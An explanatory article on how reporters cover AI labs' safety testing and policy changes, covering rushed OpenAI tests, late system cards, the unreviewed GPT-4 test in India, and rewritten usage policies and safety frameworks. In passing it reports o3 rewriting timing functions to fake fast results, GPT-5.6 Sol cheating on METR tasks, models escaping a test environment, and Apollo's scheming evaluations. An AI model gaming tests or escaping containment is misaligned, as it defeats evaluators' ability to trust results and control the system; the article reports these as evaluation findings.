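Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had told her a new model could skip a safety review. Insiders have more often complained that OpenAI rushed its tests of a model. To report this, a journalist needs a source who saw the test schedule. The Washington Post found such sources in July 2024, and the Financial Times did in April 2025.

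### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. On 12 July, The Washington Post reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure because OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

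The Post also spoke to an unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, who said that all the tests had been done, but on a compressed timeline, and that OpenAI was now "rethinking our whole way of doing it". Someone speaking for the team would normally play such a problem down, so this account is better evidence of the rush than the complaints.

A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. That is compatible with what the representative said. The disagreement was over whether a week was long enough. Readers had little to judge by, because OpenAI was using the procedure for the first time and there was no earlier test of the same kind for comparison.

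The party is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's leaders clearly expected good results, but that doesn't show they would have ignored bad ones. They did delay GPT-4o's new voice feature until the autumn to run more safety tests.

According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a White House spokeswoman told the Post that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments on independent testing. Ten days after the Post published its article, the US Senate letter to Altman cited it in a question about whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release. None of the letter's twelve questions was about how long the tests had taken.

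### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. OpenAI released the newest of these models, o3, five days later. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers now had less than a week. The word "reckless" in its headline came from one of them.

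Testing time might matter because, as Windows Central noted, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, and a one-week test would have missed them.

In April 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months after training GPT-4 making the model safer and more aligned. It is not fair to compare that whole period with a few days of testing, because the work included fixing problems as well as finding them. The drop in testing time also began before 2025, as the Post had reported a one-week test in 2024.

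The nonprofit METR had three weeks, rather than days, to evaluate o3 before its release, The Decoder reported. METR found the model cheating in about 1 to 2 per cent of test cases. In one, o3 rewrote the functions that timed its program so that the program appeared to run very fast. METR said publicly that it had tested o3 in a short time compared with o1, an earlier OpenAI model. Its statement gives the newspaper's general claim support from a named source, though METR had more time than the testers the newspaper described.

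Short summaries left out these differences. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing "but now gives just days", which was true for some testers but not for METR.

### Why a short test need not break a promise

Few safety commitments specify how long testing must last. The White House commitments require companies to test major new models but set no minimum time, so a lab that tests for a day still complies with the wording.

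OpenAI also gave two explanations for working faster, one of which was automation. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, while people might need weeks. This works well for dangers that testers have already thought of, but less well for finding new ones. OpenAI ran into this limit in 2026, when it let staff use a model that could work alone for long periods. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitoring of this internal use revealed behaviour that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

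The other explanation was that testers could start early on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is complete. Suppose a lab gives testers a checkpoint on 1 March, finishes the model on 5 April and releases it on 10 April. The company can truthfully say that testing lasted 40 days, and a tester can just as truthfully complain of having only five days with the finished model.

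A former technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released model. It could show this by running the same tests on both versions and publishing any differences.

The Financial Times's most serious finding concerned OpenAI's commitment to test specially adapted versions of its models for misuse. These tests use fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised data, to find out how much a model could help someone who wanted, for example, to build a biological weapon. They require custom datasets and outside experts. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models.

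Readers can check part of that claim in OpenAI's own safety reports. The Decoder noted that the report for o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Neither statement shows that OpenAI had run the missing tests.

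To establish whether a lab cut testing short, a reporter would need:

- the dates on which each group of testers received each version of the model;
- the list of tests planned in advance, and which ones testers finished before launch;
- the results that decision-makers had when they approved the release;
- a comparison of the version tested with the version released.

Outside testers could publish the dates if their contracts allowed it. Most of the other records belong to the lab. They would also show whether the lab had followed its own rules, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

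### Reports that came late or not at all

Reporters need no leak to discover a missing or late safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4o's system card nearly three months after the model.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | – |
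| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google's report had the shortest delay of the three late reports but attracted the most political attention. When TechCrunch asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it became generally available. But Google had opened the model to users of its free service within days of the launch. The first card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it lacked important details.

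On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter, and TIME reported it first. The lawmakers argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not excuse Google from its obligations. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. The model card had been public for four months by then, so the complaint was about the weeks when people had used the model without one.

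OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". In May, when the model came to ChatGPT, Heidecke added that it was no more intelligent than o3. This is a reasonable defence if the White House commitments cover only models more powerful than everything already on the market, but it doesn't help readers who want to know how a widely used product behaves.

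Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who both later supported Jacob Coxon's warnings, raised the alarm about Grok 4 by publicly criticising xAI for releasing it without a safety report. They worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. xAI did not immediately explain the omission to reporters. Dan Hendrycks, one of its safety advisers, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside xAI could check this until the model card was published six weeks after launch.

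The date a system card is published does not prove how long the model was tested. OpenAI published o3's system card on launch day, even though some testers said they'd had only days to examine the model.

Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. For models the law covers, reporters can now check a report's publication date against a legal deadline.

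### The GPT-4 release in India

Reporters took more than three years to work out how people in India came to use an early GPT-4 before a required safety review was complete. The first clue came in late 2022, when an Indian user complained on a Microsoft forum about the behaviour of a chatbot in Bing, the company's search engine.

Few people noticed until February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with the same chatbot, code-named Sydney. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have used it months earlier. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with drawing attention to the evidence. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020", but did not say which model Indian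 users had used in late 2022.

None of this showed that anyone had bypassed a review. Daniel Kokotajlo alleged this in June 2024, though Platformer noted that The New York Times reported only what "some employees believed". Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places this confirmation after The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. That must be wrong because Senator Warren's office had already recorded Microsoft's reversal in August 2024.

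In New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that an OpenAI employee took the board member Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. They also quoted Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

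The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies, was responsible for the review. Microsoft has written that the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their "first release or downstream deployment", and it lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its worldwide launch in 2023, but that would have been too late for the users in India.

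Microsoft bears more of the blame for the release than headlines about OpenAI suggest. According to Madhyamam Online, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell his board. The rule at issue was the companies' own, and they broke no public pledge to governments because the test took place months before the White House commitments.

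McCauley later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that, in a video deposition played in May 2026, she said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Its account of her testimony does not mention India, so it supports her general complaint about Altman but not the details of this episode.

Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. They claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom they paid to testify, said in answer to a hypothetical question that no board should accept such conduct. He had not witnessed the events himself. The two cases are separate, although both involve GPT-4 and a missing review.

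### Is testing time public now?

Labs and their outside testers still do not routinely say how long a test lasted. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that listed what OpenAI had provided, including the final version of the model and access to its raw written reasoning. The old complaint about checkpoints therefore did not apply, but METR did not say when testing began or how many days it lasted.

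METR's main problem was that the model cheated, which more time might not have solved. METR tried to estimate how long tasks could be, in human working time, before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

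*Scheming research*, a list of evaluations by the safety organisation Apollo Research, shows that testing practice varies. Apollo tested a "near-final checkpoint" of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. It also worked with a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, but declined to give any formal assessment. The entries don't include how many days Apollo had.

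Reports of rushed tests continued in September 2026, when The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped a test environment. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' republication of the story. This time the warnings were in emails, which are better evidence than anyone's memory of feeling rushed. These employees feared that the test itself was not secure, whereas the worry in 2024 was that a hurried test would miss something.

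OpenAI has since shown that it can delay its plans. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI cancelled a release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). These decisions came after a serious incident, so they are weak evidence of how the company treats an ordinary deadline.

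By December the argument had shifted from how much time testers got to how much access they had. Apollo was running a four-month pilot evaluation of whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users, far longer than the few days some testers had with o3. But Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" that September. OpenAI said the pilot included models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff. OpenAI can remove confidential material from Apollo's final report, but Apollo says its evaluators can publicly describe any limits they encounter.

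## How do reporters catch policy changes that companies do not announce?

Reporters can catch an unannounced change to a published policy by comparing the current page with an old copy, and readers can check the two versions for themselves. This doesn't require a source, whereas journalists needed one who had seen the schedule to report that OpenAI had rushed a safety test. The comparison can't show why the company made the change or whether it now behaves differently.

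### How to compare two versions of a page

1. Save a dated copy of the page. A reporter who didn't do this in time can often find one in a web archive such as the Internet Archive, which stores copies of public pages and records when it captured each one.
2. Compare the old copy with the live page line by line. Software can mark every addition and deletion. If the company has rewritten the whole page, though, the software will mark nearly everything, and the reporter has to list each promise in the old text and look for it in the new one.
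3. Work out when the text changed. This must have happened between the last archived copy with the old wording and the first with the new wording.
4. Check whether the company has moved the text to another page.
5. Ask the company why it made the change.

The third step often leaves a wide range of possible dates for the change. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* cited a copy of Google's AI Principles from 22 February 2024, almost a year before the company removed its pledge on weapons. That copy proves that Google had made the pledge but doesn't show when the company dropped it. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* narrowed the range to days by reporting that the passage was still there the week before.

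The date shown on a web page can also mislead. An archived page from Anthropic (2024) has the line "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", yet it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. Someone must have edited the text without changing the date.

Reporters who skip the fourth step can mistake routine website maintenance for a scandal. In May 2026, a US government page about security tests of AI models from Microsoft, Google and xAI was replaced by an error message. The link later redirected to the website of the office that runs the tests, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. A redirect is a reason to look for the old text before reporting that the government had dropped the tests, though it doesn't prove that the text survived.

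### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

On 12 January 2024, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported a change OpenAI had made to its usage policies two days earlier.

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
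| Weapons | Bans "weapons development" | Bans using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | Bans "military and warfare" | No mention |

The rule on weapons became slightly broader, covering their use as well as their development. The important change was the removal of the ban on military use. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of both versions, so readers could compare them without relying on either outlet's summary.

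OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company had wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply". He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the new policy was meant to provide clarity and "the ability to have these discussions". This email seems to be the statement that The Intercept added to its article four days after publication.

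The second explanation is much more convincing. OpenAI might have rewritten the page to simplify its language, but "military and warfare" was already short and easy to understand.

"Quietly" was a fair description because OpenAI presented the rewrite as an improvement in readability and explained its interest in military work only when a reporter asked. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until The Intercept reported it.

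Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI and warfare, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it didn't directly develop weapons, "narrowly defined". In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on anti-drone systems. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Another Pentagon deal led Caitlin Kalinowski to resign in March 2026.

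OpenAI probably could not have signed these deals under the old policy, but the old ban may not have kept the armed forces from using ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 there were signs that US military personnel were using customised versions of the chatbot to speed up paperwork.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it listed four kinds of technology:

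- those likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- those whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google removed this list on 4 February 2025. For the Bloomberg report *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared screenshots of the old page with the live one and asked the company for comment. TechCrunch credited Bloomberg with spotting the change first, while Shacknews' *Google removes pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* credited The Washington Post, which had used an Internet Archive copy.

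Google replied to Bloomberg with a blog post it had published the same day, *Responsible AI*. In it, two senior executives wrote that the company was updating its principles to focus on "three core tenets": innovation, responsible development and collaboration. They mentioned the global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, but did not mention weapons, surveillance or the missing list.

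Google also kept its 2018 post online, including the full list of ruled-out uses, and added a dated note at the top to tell readers that the principles had changed. This suggests that it was not trying to hide the old pledge.

Some outlets called the change quiet in their headlines anyway. The Daily Beast ran the headline *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*, although its article mentioned the note on the 2018 post. MacTrast closely followed TechCrunch's story but added "quietly" to its headline, *Google Quietly Removes Pledge to Not Use AI For Weapons or Surveillance*. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, wrote in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google had "announced an overhaul".

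Google announced new principles but didn't tell readers which promises it had removed, so "quietly" is a fair description of the removal but not of the whole update. *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025) describes this most accurately, saying that Google "didn't highlight this change".

Comparing the list with the new text also shows that Google kept parts of the list. In the same blog post, the company said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, a test it had also used in 2018. The post contains no equivalent of the specific promises about weapons and surveillance.

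Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". She may be right, but the edit shows only that Google no longer rules this out. A journalist would need a contract or a product to report that it had happened. The old principles also allowed some military work. In 2018 Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

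### Anthropic's White House commitments

Anthropic opened a web page in November 2024 to track its voluntary commitments, including those it made to the White House in July 2023. In March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors such pages, posted on X that the White House commitments had disappeared from the page.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on X, "This isn't a change in substance." He said the company was still following the commitments and was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported his reply and took it to mean that the removal was unintentional. The words it quoted don't establish this, because Clark could have said the same thing if someone had deleted the commitments on purpose and Anthropic had then changed its mind.

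The removal may have been an accident or a clumsy redesign. Anthropic had also renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub", which suggests that it was reorganising the material at the time. And it left up a separate set of Biden-era White House commitments on sexual abuse images. A company trying to erase its association with the previous administration would probably have removed both sets, although the new administration may have found the second less objectionable.

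The 28 August version of the page (Anthropic, 2025) lists the commitments again, fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. Even if Anthropic had not restored them, deleting the text alone would not have withdrawn them, because the companies had meant them to last until regulation replaced them.

"Quietly" was literally true, since Anthropic hadn't announced the removal, but it suggested a retreat that the evidence didn't support. Reporters also use the word freely. When Anthropic first put its list of promises online, Swift (2024) wrote in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the company had "quietly published" it.

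Anthropic has since made this kind of check easier. The July 2026 version of the page (Anthropic, 2026) links to archived versions for each half-year since January 2025. These help reporters find lasting changes, but one copy every six months could easily miss a deletion that the company reversed within weeks, so reporters still need copies saved by someone outside the company.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

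A US nonprofit must describe its mission or main activities in an annual tax return, Form 990, which the government makes public. The tax authorities can use the description to judge whether the organisation should remain tax-exempt. A reporter who wants to compare OpenAI's descriptions has an official copy for every year and doesn't need a web archive.

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected the statements for 2016 to 2024 and put them into Git, a program that software developers use to record each version of a file. Git then displayed every edit:

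- In 2018 OpenAI dropped the sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing its plans.
- In 2020 it cut "as a whole" from the phrase "benefit humanity as a whole".
- In 2021 its goal changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself.
- In 2022 it added the word "safely", and wrote that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".
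- In 2024 it replaced the whole statement with a single sentence.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The return became public in November 2025, a month after OpenAI reached an agreement with two state attorneys general to restructure as a more traditional for-profit company.

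The story reached a wide audience in February 2026 through a Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). It contained two mistakes that readers could have found by checking the statements printed at the end. There were six versions of the statement, so it had changed five times, not six. Gioino also wrote that "safely" had appeared in every previous filing, when it had appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023. But "safe AI technology" had been there since 2016, so Gioino was right that the 2024 statement was the first with no reference to safety.

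Gioino credited the discovery to Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability. Ebrahim argued in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. But since publishing its charter in 2018, OpenAI had publicly stated its mission in nearly the same words that the new tax return uses, so the edit is weak evidence of a new attitude in 2025.

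Ebrahim's argument about accountability is better. Under the restructuring agreement, the for-profit company's board must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. If the mission doesn't mention safety, he argued, it will be hard to hold the board to safety. But the same agreement gives a safety committee of the nonprofit's board powers that could include halting a release, which is more specific than the word "safely" on a tax form. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may be the greater loss. It had been in every return since 2016, and the new mission contains nothing like it.

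Ebrahim wrote that the change had "largely gone unreported". This is fairer than calling it quiet, which neither Ebrahim nor Gioino did, because OpenAI had published the new wording in a document that few people had read.

### Did OpenAI rewrite the history of GPT-2?

A company can also change its account of its past actions. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous October, accused the company of "rewriting" the history of GPT-2, a language model it had announced in February 2019. Nolan (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

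OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it was worried about misuse. It gave some news outlets access to a demonstration, later released a partial version, and published the full model months after that. At the time, some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated or the company was looking for publicity.

In a new post about its approach to safety, OpenAI presented this caution as the product of an outdated theory that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Under that theory, the company argued, it made sense to practise by treating weak models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it said it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and improving the safeguards.

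Brundage, who had been closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2's release, praised most of the post but rejected this part. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy because the company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

Reporters can check part of this. OpenAI did release GPT-2 in stages, which supports Brundage's claim that the release resembled iterative deployment. OpenAI's stated reason, that people might misuse GPT-2, also supports him because it doesn't depend on any theory about how AGI will arrive. But several people took part in the decision, and some of them may have had such a theory in mind. Brundage was also defending work he had helped with. Emails or meeting notes from 2019 would be better evidence than his memory or OpenAI's post.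 OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, and Brundage declined to comment further.

He cared about the history because of how OpenAI might use it. He argued that if the company treats its caution in 2019 as a mistake, people who want to delay a future model will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, similarly told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to be "offering potential future justifications" for actions that might not match its earlier safety standards.

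## How were rewritten safety frameworks reported?

In April 2025, a month after the dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Both companies announced the changes and gave reasons for them. Reporters had to work out which of the many changes mattered most.

Journalists also had to decide whether to write that a lab had broken its framework or revised it. A lab breaks its framework when it does something the current text forbids, such as training a model without the required safeguards, and revises it when it changes the text first. A journalist can report a revision by comparing two documents, but needs evidence of what the lab did to report a breach. The difference can be slight in practice, because a company that changes a rule just before it applies gains much the same freedom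 as one that breaks it.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

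The new clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company could then lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, and could go ahead only if it:

- judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
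- publicly acknowledged the change;
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support this.

OpenAI would break the framework if it used the clause without announcing it. The condition about overall risk is much weaker, because OpenAI judges for itself whether the condition is met. If a dangerous model is already available, OpenAI can easily argue that a second one adds little risk.

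OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for instance to swing an election. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that the company would handle it through its rules on political campaigning and lobbying, its published guidance on how models should behave, and investigations of misuse.

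### Which change made the headline

TechCrunch put the clause about rivals in its headline, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Fortune's headline for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) focused on persuasion, saying that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) began with new categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities. It also reported the removal of persuasion but did not mention the clause about rivals.

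The word "adjust" came from OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gave the conditions in the next sentence. Goldman and Kahn quoted the sentence about adjusting but not the conditions. They also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but their Fortune article left out the requirement that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival. The Decoder's one sentence on the clause included one of the conditions, that overall risk must not increase.

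Fortune also made the new rules on release sound like a bigger change than they were. It reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". In the 2023 framework, that limit applied to a model's risk score after OpenAI added safeguards. Both versions therefore let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

Headlines reasonably focused on persuasion, because OpenAI was dropping the category as the risk grew. Axios noted that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. But a medium score had never been enough to stop a release. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI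 told Fortune that persuasion is hard to test before release and that handling it through terms of service seemed reasonable.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Four days before the new framework came out, the Financial Times had questioned whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment to run those tests. The new framework mentions fine-tuning as an example of what testers might do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI had therefore weakened the commitment within days of the newspaper's report. The company may have written the new text long before the story appeared, but reporters could have connected the two, and the timing was worth asking about. Fortune reported Adler's criticism in the body of its article, along with his remark that he was "overall happy" with the update.

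### Anthropic's pledge to pause, and the changes few people noticed

In the first version of its RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the security measures in place. This was more direct than Anthropic's description of a pause as something the policy "implicitly requires".

Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities every three months, and also each time the model's effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give an early warning, with a safety margin. If a model set off a warning and the security for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its security measures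 in place.

Anthropic allowed for loosening these rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, but not because of ordinary competition. In a footnote about how to measure a model's danger, the company wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic weakened this position in version 2.0, in October 2024, a change Williams and Freund traced in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was "on track to imminently pass" it. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic added this clause six months before OpenAI published a similar one, and Anthropic's was looser in one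 respect, since a rival only had to be close to the threshold. But Anthropic's clause was in a footnote and drew much less notice than OpenAI's, which made a headline.

Version 2.0 also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed a few cases where it had not met the full letter of the old policy, including a set of tests it finished three days late. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal.

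In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this promise. In the shorter log on its website, it called the March changes "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced, so a reporter who read only the web page would not have learned that a promise had been dropped.

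In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. This may be right, but the company made the standard easier to meet just before putting the level 3 safeguards into use that same month, and the change deserved more attention than most readers would give to an edited footnote.

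### What replaced the pledge in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which removed the general promise to pause and introduced four things in its place. The new version did not weaken the safeguards already in use.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap was a public list of goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search those records for threats. Anthropic promised to report whether it met the goals, but called them "not hard commitments".

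It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally, whereas a system card normally covers one model. The company has to explain in each report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Outside experts would review these reports, but Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge the risk. A highly capable model is one that could fit two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. At launch, it wrote that its current models did not yet require an outside review, though it was running trials.

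The last replacement was a promise to delay development of highly capable models in circumstances that depend on what rivals are doing. The table shows how Anthropic changed its promise about models whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
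| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row matters most because several companies are close together at the front of the field and their safeguards vary. Williams and Freund described the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it might relax if rivals did less. It now starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if rivals adopt stricter ones, or if it is clearly ahead.

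### How TIME reported it

TIME published *Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* at 3 pm in New York on the day the policy took effect, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry that preserves the headline and extracts. TIME had read the new policy in advance and interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic was about to publish the policy anyway, and its cooperation made the story an exclusive, but TIME still gave it a critical headline.

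Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

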